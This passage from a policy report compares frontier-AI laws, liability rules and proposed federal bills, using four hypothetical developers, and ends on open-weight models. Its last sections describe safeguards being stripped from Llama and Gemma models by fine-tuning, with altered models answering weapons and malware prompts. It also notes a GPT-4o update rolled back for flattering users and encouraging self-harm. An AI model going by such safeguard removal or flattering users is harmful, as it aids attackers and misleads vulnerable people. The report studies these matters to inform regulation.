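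The Chinese rules apply to C only if selling to clinics counts as providing a service to the public. It is also unclear whether D provides a "service" just by uploading a file. These rules come closer than the others to covering every provider, but they were written for services, and people can run downloaded weights without one.

In the table, A is assumed to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, to earn more than $500 million a year and to operate in every jurisdiction listed. B has published the model from the worked example, and C and D have each fine-tuned it.

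| Law | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Full duties, including those for systemic risk | Basic duties, reduced to two if the licence is fully open | None as a modifier | None as a modifier |
| California SB 53 | Full duties | None | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full duties, including registration | None | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Full duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | None | None | None |
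| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety and transparency duties | Transparency duties if it offers a service there | Transparency duties if it sells there | Probably none |
| China's generative AI measures | Filing for a public chatbot | Filing for a public chatbot | Depends on whether clinics are "the public" | Unclear |

The table shows legal reach only and leaves enforcement aside.

### Why legislators stop at the largest companies

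Cost is the most obvious reason to exempt small developers. A safety framework, a risk assessment and an outside audit are minor expenses for a company that spends billions on training, but they could close a firm of ten people. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, defends his federal bill partly on this ground. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes him as saying that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" while giving developers clear rules.

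The laws also focus on the largest models because legislators think the danger lies there. The American state laws concern catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through such routes as biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The first model able to help cause a catastrophe, if there ever is one, will probably be one of the largest. A regulator with a small staff can watch a handful of companies closely, but would learn little from large numbers of filings about low-risk uses such as medical note-taking.

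Some legislators have tried to cover developers who spend less. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning runs that cost at least $10 million in compute. An early version of RAISE covered models made by distillation if the compute cost at least $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS suspects that the New York legislators were worried about DeepSeek's R1 and dropped the clause when they saw that other techniques could produce small, powerful models too. Neither clause would have covered D, whose fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of either threshold.

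In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom made the standard objection to thresholds. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The objection becomes stronger as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is less than B used and well below even the European threshold.

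A defender of thresholds can reply that a capability is most dangerous when it is new, and that by the time it reaches small models other people have had time to prepare. This has some merit for software flaws, which companies can patch. It is less convincing for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues put the gap between closed and open-weight models at less than a year, and preparation may take far longer than that. The reply also concerns only how capable a model is. D makes B's model more dangerous by removing a safeguard, without adding any capability.

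The European AI Office can extend its coverage to a smaller model, which in principle answers Newsom's point. But the Office must first know that the model exists and have some reason to think it dangerous, which is plausible for a well-known release by B and much less so for one upload among three million. California considered a weaker version of this power for SB 53, but the legislature dropped it. The attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but covering them would have required a new law.

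### What the bills in Congress would cover

Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by early December 2026. Several bills would create one, and nearly all of them keep the focus on large developers.

The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers in three tiers:

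- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a risk framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Department of Commerce.
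- A very large frontier developer had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. It must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The bill requires officials to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, which the officials would have no power to do.

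The bill is also unclear about someone who fine-tunes a model that is already above 10²⁶. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, a person who adds $25 of fine-tuning to such a model has trained a frontier model and must publish a report. On a narrow reading, which seems more natural, a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute. SB 53 has nearly the same wording and the same ambiguity. The federal bill also applies to an "entity" without defining the word, so a court would have to decide whether D is one.

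Its emergency powers come closer to covering derivatives. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension order would also cover versions that anyone makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging its weights. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. The order would therefore cover D's altered copy, but it probably would not bind D, who works alone.

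Trahan has since been reworking the bill. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. It would also protect stricter state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had published only a summary by the end of November. Those reports don't indicate that the new version would cover smaller developers.

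Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft is private, but *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says it puts into legal form a framework the company published in June. That framework covers developers of very large models if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. It would therefore cover the start-up with $2 billion and no customers if the start-up budgeted more than half of that money for AI research in a single year. The FRONTIER Act would leave that company in its lowest tier until it had some revenue.

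The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, sets its thresholds in dollars instead of FLOP. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) gives the bill's two tests for coverage: training the system must cost over $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

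B would fail both tests. Its training run cost $7.5 million under the earlier assumptions, and a company that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing directly from the model, however many people use it. The cost test also becomes looser as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million buys more FLOP each year. Leaving B out of this particular bill makes some sense, because B cannot shut down the copies other people hold.

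The American AI Security Act would require a review before release, whereas the White House's existing framework for testing models is voluntary. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers of "covered foundation models" would have to give the National Security Agency access before first release and again after substantial modifications, for a review of 30 days with a possible extension of 30 more. The bill could reach people like C if Commerce, which would write the regulations, required whoever modified a model to submit it. If only the original developer had that duty, the bill would be another law that covers A and perhaps B but not C.

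Republican and Democratic negotiators in the Senate have discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, says the duty would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September.

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

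Each federal proposal raises the question of how far it should preempt, or override, state laws. If a federal law is a floor, states may impose stricter duties on the same subject, but if it is a ceiling, they may not. Both terms describe what is left to the states, not how many developers the law covers. A federal "floor" for developers above 10²⁶ FLOP would set no minimum for developers below that threshold.

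As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases.

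The debate has mostly missed how the preemption clause affects small developers. The bill's duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the clause has a separate definition of a developer, which includes any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. If Illinois required everyone who publishes a model to report serious misuse of it, the bill would stop the state from applying that rule to C, even though C has no duty to report anything under the bill itself. Congress would therefore leave a large group of developers below the threshold unregulated and forbid the states to regulate them in these areas.

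Simple prohibitions would fare better. A state ban on training a model with nerve-agent data would probably survive because it requires no disclosure, audit or report. Such prohibitions matter for a minimum standard because they are the rules that C and D can most easily obey. A state could keep them but would lose the power to add even a very light reporting duty.

Supporters of a ceiling argue mainly from the cost of compliance. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair worry about state AI law in general, but a weak objection to the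 three frontier laws, which are very similar to one another and don't apply to small businesses.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is of little use for judging the value of overriding three laws that apply to a handful of companies.

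Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a ceiling would freeze the rules in a field that changes quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, argued this at the same debate. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wanted states to keep authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. His own bill, HB 286, used the familiar thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million. It died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

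The dispute was sharper over the Great American AI Act, a June draft that later developed into the FRONTIER Act and would have preempted state rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In a June question-and-answer sheet, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers of public generative AI systems to describe their training data. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold and covers people who fine-tune, so it is one of the few American AI laws that could apply to C.

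Trahan's summary of 19 November makes the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling. It would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one and override weaker ones. That would remove the gap described above, at least if a state rule for C counts as more protective than no rule. That standard will be hard to apply in other cases. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but for fewer kinds of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether the state law is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who decides as an open question.

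The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the power to override state laws. The Senate showed little support for a broad override in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

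None of the House bills had received a final vote by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act in two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology. The Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards, so the version that preserves stricter state laws has better prospects in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

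## Which legal rules already apply to everyone?

C and D fall below nearly every threshold in AI-specific law, but general law still applies to them. Courts can convict them of crimes or order them to pay for injuries regardless of their compute or revenue. European legislators have also written a few rules on AI and software that cover small or unpaid developers. These laws provide part of a minimum standard, but each leaves out some of the people or some of the harms that matter most.

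### Criminal law

Suppose a stranger uses D's altered copy of B's model to write malicious software. The software shuts down a hospital's computers, which interrupts a patient's treatment and injures the patient. The stranger has committed several crimes. Whether D or B has also committed one depends mainly on what they knew and intended.

To convict D as an accomplice, an English prosecutor must prove that D intended to assist or encourage the crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that foreseeing a crime is evidence of that intention but does not amount to it. American federal law also requires intent to help. D wanted a model that refuses nothing, and may have had no particular crime in mind. The case against D would be much stronger if D had advertised the model to hackers. B has a good defence, since it trained the model to refuse such requests.

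The law on weapons information has a similar limit. Since 1999, a US statute has banned distributing instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them for a violent federal crime. It also bans giving them to a particular person the distributor knows is planning such a crime. An anonymous public upload would seldom meet either test.

Criminal law therefore covers all four actors but mostly punishes people who mean to do harm or knowingly help with it. Some offences, such as gross negligence manslaughter in England, also punish extreme carelessness. But the prosecutor must prove a duty of care, a breach of it and a causal link to the death, which are also the obstacles in a civil claim.

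### Negligence

An injured patient could sue for negligence without proving that anyone meant harm. The details vary by country, but American and English courts broadly require proof of a duty, a breach, causation and foreseeable harm.

Courts more readily find a duty of care when the defendant's own conduct creates a risk of physical injury. They are much more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate crime. The patient would argue that B created the danger by publishing the weights, and B would reply that it had no control over the stranger. The patient's argument is stronger against D, who deliberately removed a safeguard. If the hospital sued only for lost income, it would face a further obstacle, because courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss.

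To prove a breach, the patient must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Following common practice is not always enough. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, recall a 1932 American case in which the court faulted a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this reasoning into a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if

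cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose B could have filtered dangerous material out of its training data for $200,000. If the filter would have cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by 1 in 1,000, it was worth $500,000, and B was negligent to skip it. If the reduction was only 1 in 10,000, the filter was worth $50,000, less than it cost, so B was not negligent. Probably no one can estimate such reductions to within a factor of ten.

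Courts can also look to published standards. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, already have potential legal weight because a court may use them to decide what is reasonable. This argument is plausible for testing and record-keeping, but weaker for the decision to publish weights, because the industry has no commonly adopted standard for that decision.

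The claim is most likely to fail on causation. The patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the release. The stranger ran the model on a private computer, so neither B nor D has a record of it. Even if the police seize the computer, B can argue that the stranger would otherwise have used one of the many other models available. The stranger also committed a deliberate crime between the release and the injury, and courts have often treated such crimes as breaking the chain of causation. They are less likely to do so when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

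Foreseeability is probably the easiest part for the patient to prove, because the patient only has to show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. Developers know that people fine-tune models to remove refusals, and B's safety report may warn about cyberattacks. If it does, that frankness would help the people suing B, which gives developers a reason to write vague reports.

Kierans and colleagues want developers to stay responsible for downstream harm even when others misuse their systems. They draw on nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if their security was inadequate. The comparison fits A better than B. If a thief steals A's weights from a badly protected server, A has failed to guard something dangerous, like a careless nuclear operator. B published its weights on purpose, so the dispute would be about whether it should have done so.

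The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases, but abandoned it in early 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

A claim against C would be simpler. If C's software leaves a patient's allergy out of the medical notes and a doctor then prescribes the wrong drug, the injury does not involve a criminal's actions, and the clinic has the notes as evidence. D is the hardest to sue because the patient does not know whom to name in the claim and D may have no money to pay it.

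### The AI Act's prohibitions and open-source systems

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four provisions of the AI Act that exempt open-source work from some obligations. The broadest is Article 2(12), under which the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". The Act still applies to open-source systems that are high-risk, that fall under the prohibited practices in Article 5, or that fall under the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made content in Article 50.

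Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned practices such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children, and scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. A volunteer who releases a system for one of these purposes cannot use its open licence as a defence. The ban has no compute or revenue threshold. A provider can be any "natural or legal person", and the definition in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), an online edition of the law, includes people who supply a system free of charge.

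This division suits minimum obligations, since even a volunteer has the resources to obey a prohibition. But Article 5 does not apply to everyone, for three reasons.

The article's ban applies to AI *systems*. The Act treats weights alone as a *model*, which needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. D's upload of a weights file may therefore fall outside the ban. A finished application would be a system, but "placing on the market" requires a commercial activity, and D may not be engaged in one. A regulator could argue that D has instead put the system "into service", a term whose definition does not mention commerce, but that argument is uncertain.

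Article 2(10), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity".

None of the prohibited practices concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. D could remove every refusal from B's model without engaging in any of these practices.

### The European bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material

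Two new prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July, added them mainly in response to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude.

The amended text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(bb) applies the same prohibition to child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, with no exception for consent. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines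 that get such material removed, notes in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generative tools can produce it without starting from a photograph of a real child.

The tests for providers and deployers differ. A provider breaches either ban in one of two cases:

- producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design or capabilities make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

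A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. A clinic that uses a badly protected image generator for anatomical drawings therefore doesn't breach the ban, even if the generator's provider does.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report it. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, and this passage seems slightly more lenient than the article, which requires measures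 "to reliably prevent" the material.

A can use all of these methods. If B publishes an image generator, it can clean the data and train the model to refuse, but it cannot filter what other people type into their own copies. The recital allows for this. Its description of how providers should correct misuse takes into account the "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". B's main uncertainty is whether fine-tuning counts as "significant technical modification". If the test is how much the model's behaviour changes, removing its refusals is significant, and B need not guard against it. If the test is effort, a cheap fine-tuning run that anyone can copy from a tutorial may not be significant, and B might have to make its safeguards survive fine-tuning.

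The bans would rarely cause C problems unless it built image tools. If it did, it would need to test them carefully, because a developer who checks whether a system can produce child abuse material may create some. The second ban can allow testing where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the law permits the act in the circumstances. The recitals list red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as a legitimate case. But a small firm may not know whether its country's law protects it, and should find out before it starts testing.

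For D, much depends on whether the upload counts as a system and whether it is commercial. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is probably exempt as a private user, even though this is close to the typical case people have in mind, so criminal law has to deal with it. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing such images by June 2027 where publication is likely to cause serious harm.

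National authorities and the European AI Office enforce the bans. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports maximum fines of €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For small firms, the lower figure applies, so if C had a turnover of €1 million, it could be fined at most €70,000. Individuals can complain to an authority or go to court themselves. On the first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. It has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

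EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a European network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but calls the bans rushed. It says legislators should have used the review procedure already in Article 112 of the Act. It also objects that European companies may still export systems prohibited within the EU. The export objection matters more for a minimum standard, because a rule about what people may make should not depend on where the victim lives.

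### American and British offences

The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime for "any person" to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, including a realistic fake. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms of any size that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

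The Act targets the image, so D commits no offence under it by uploading a nudification model. A user who makes an image and keeps it private also commits no offence under the Act. Prosecutors do not have to prove anything about the model that produced the image, which makes the offence easier to prosecute, but the Act does not restrict the supply of tools.

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes information in electronic form, so it should cover a file of model weights. Unlike the AI Act, the offence does not distinguish between models and systems or require commercial activity.

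The British offence also avoids the causation problem that defeats most negligence claims. If D fine-tunes a model to make child abuse images, the prosecutor does not need to find an image, a victim or a later user. The offence would probably not cover B's general-purpose model, because nobody made it for that purpose. It is less clear whether the offence would cover a model from which D had removed all refusals, since D adapted it to answer everything and making these images would be only one of its uses.

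This approach works because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to own such a tool. A similar offence would be much harder to draft for models that help with cyberattacks, because security staff use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well the European rules worked before December. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes. Of those, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. But only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others appeared on pages that advertise nudification tools next to a politician's photograph, or in leftover search results.

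Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They recommend that the new ban also cover those advertising pages and the misuse of open-weight models. The ban already covers deployers who misuse a lawful model for this purpose, so it most clearly leaves out misuse by private users.

### Product liability stops at the unpaid author

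The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

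Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects and the unpaid author is not. If C had based its note-taking product on a hobbyist's free model, and a flaw in the model had caused the missing allergy, the patient could claim from C but not from the hobbyist.

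The exclusion might not protect B. A company that publishes weights for free to win customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially, so B, as the maker of a defective component, could be liable alongside C.

This arrangement gives C a reason to check what it uses and the patient an identifiable party to sue. But it applies only when a firm has built the work into a product. When a criminal runs D's model directly, there is no such firm, and the directive leaves the victim with the ordinary negligence claim. Minimum obligations based only on product liability would therefore not cover D.

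### The Cyber Resilience Act and its stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for hardware and software. Parts of it began to apply in September 2026, and it takes full effect in December 2027. Manufacturers have the main duties, including fixing vulnerabilities and checking the components they use. According to *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026), by the international law firm BCLP, the Act does not cover software authors who take donations without making a profit, or people who contribute code to a project that someone else controls. An author who charges more for technical support than it costs to provide can lose that exemption.

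Legislators created a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as open-source foundations, which sell nothing themselves but support software that many businesses depend on. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a "legal person, other than a manufacturer", whose purpose is to provide sustained support for particular open-source products intended for commercial use, and which ensures that those products remain viable. The Linux Foundation describes the law as the first EU legislation to recognise such organisations.

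A steward has only a few duties under Article 24. It must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the documentation when they ask. To the extent that the steward helps develop the product, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaching the Act (Article 64(10)), but they must require it to correct any breach (Article 52).

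Article 25 lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes through which developers, users or others assess whether open-source software meets all or some of the Act's requirements (Springlex, *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software*, 2024). A manufacturer could then rely on the result when checking a component.

The Cyber Resilience Act's stewardship rules are the closest enacted precedent for a compulsory minimum with fuller commitments on top. They combine a short list of duties for organisations outside the commercial market with an optional programme for those willing to go further. By contrast, the Product Liability Directive places no duties on unpaid authors, and the AI Act's prohibitions have no voluntary layer. The stewardship rules also have a counterpart to the clause on legal status in Common Article 3. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, a guide from an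 open-source security foundation, notes that stewards may not put the CE marking, the European sign of conformity, on the products they support, so meeting the light duties does not let a steward present its software as officially approved.

Legislators could similarly require organisations that maintain open-weight models to have a short safety policy, provide a contact for reports of misuse and cooperate with regulators, none of which needs a large staff. But the precedent has limits. A steward must be a legal person, so the rules leave out individuals like D and the lone volunteer who maintains a popular project. C, which sells its software, would normally be a manufacturer with the full duties. The Act was also written for vulnerabilities in code, which a maintainer can usually patch, and it is debatable whether weights alone count as software under its definition. There is also no record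 yet of how well stewards comply without the threat of fines.

Open-source groups disagree about whether the voluntary part will stay voluntary. Giacomoni (2026), in *ORC's Joint Statement*, presents the case for attestation, saying that a recognised format for security information would spare projects repeated questions from manufacturers and could bring them long-term funding. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, warns that if manufacturers rely on software authors' own attestations, those authors will face the pressure over liability that legislators had deliberately removed. Both outcomes are possible, depending largely on who does the assessment and who pays for it. If the manufacturer pays an outside assessor, the author can carry on as before, but if every large customer expects the author to sign, a small project may have to choose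 between doing unpaid compliance work and losing its users.

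## What changes once the weights can be copied?

Suppose that three months after a model's release, researchers find that it reliably helps people break into hospital computers. A regulator's options depend on who holds the weights. If the model is A's, every request passes through computers that A controls, so A can carry out almost any order at once, whereas B can do much less if the model is B's and its weights have been published.

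| Order | A, with a closed model | B, after publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | A searches its logs for requests that look like attacks | B can see only the people who use its own service, if it has one |
| Block a user | A closes the account, though the user may open another | B cannot stop anyone who already has a copy |
| Patch the model | A replaces the model for every customer | B publishes a corrected version, and each holder of the old one decides whether to switch |
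| Withdraw the model | A switches it off | B deletes its download page, and existing copies keep working |

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes matching access to risk, identifies other powers that a host has, such as limiting how fast a customer can send requests and investigating abuse. The developer loses all these powers over downloaded copies.

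Regulators keep some control once the weights can be copied. Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them as a service, and a regulator can give that company the same orders it gives A. It can also order C to stop selling its note-taking product, because it can locate C. The orders fail against people like D, who run a private copy.

The duties in a floor therefore can't simply be the ones that suit A. If every developer had to be able to withdraw its model, nobody could lawfully publish weights. A legislator might want that result for certain models, but should then limit publication explicitly.

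### Why nobody can recall a copy

Weights are a file, and a copy of the file runs without B's permission. It doesn't need to contact B, and it doesn't expire.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. If someone had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it. Taking down the old file would have made it harder to find, but would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

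On A's service, every request to the model must pass through the filter, but D can run B's weights without a filter. D can also remove trained refusals, though that requires altering the model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how well models resist hostile prompts, but warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it scores.

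Changes also accumulate. Suppose a hobbyist compresses B's model to fit on a laptop. D takes the compressed copy and removes the refusals, and a stranger merges D's version with a model that is good at programming. A small firm then builds the result into a coding assistant, which helps a user commit fraud. The model B tested behaves quite differently from the one in the assistant. The hobbyist did not intend to change the safeguards, the stranger may not know what D did, and the firm may know only the pseudonym of the last person in the chain.

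Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model provides little information about its derivatives, and that accountability weakens with each new upload. Casper and colleagues add that these chains of uploads often cross borders, and that any one person in a chain can introduce harmful behaviour. Minimum obligations could make each person responsible for their own change. That is fair in principle, but an investigator would still have to work out which change caused the harm, and nobody in the chain had to keep a record.

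### How quickly safeguards come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using publicly available software and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper and Alice, an AI safety group, also tested altered models with prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, and the models responded. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma 3, answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd and wrote code for stealing credit card details. The Irish Times reprinted the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

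The report shows that removing safeguards takes little time or skill. An earlier experiment that Toh and Jain cite, on a large Llama 2 model, cost less than $200 in computing. The report does not give the number of prompts or the share that the models answered, and it does not assess whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

The software's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an incentive to report large ones. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one person or program can download a file many times. But the number of models is plausible, since Casper and colleagues also describe thousands of open-weight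 text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. If all 3,500 were on Hugging Face, they would make up about 0.1% of its repositories, so they are a small part of what people do with open weights.

There is also evidence of harm outside tests. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

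Google told the newspaper that this kind of alteration is a known technical challenge for all open models, and that its own models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it does not publish versions it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. These safeguards all apply before release, and neither company claimed any control afterwards.

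Some developers publish models with few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking or in dual-use biology, which can serve medicine or weapons. This suggests that D would have had little to remove, although a model shouldn't refuse every such task, because defenders and doctors need some of the same help.

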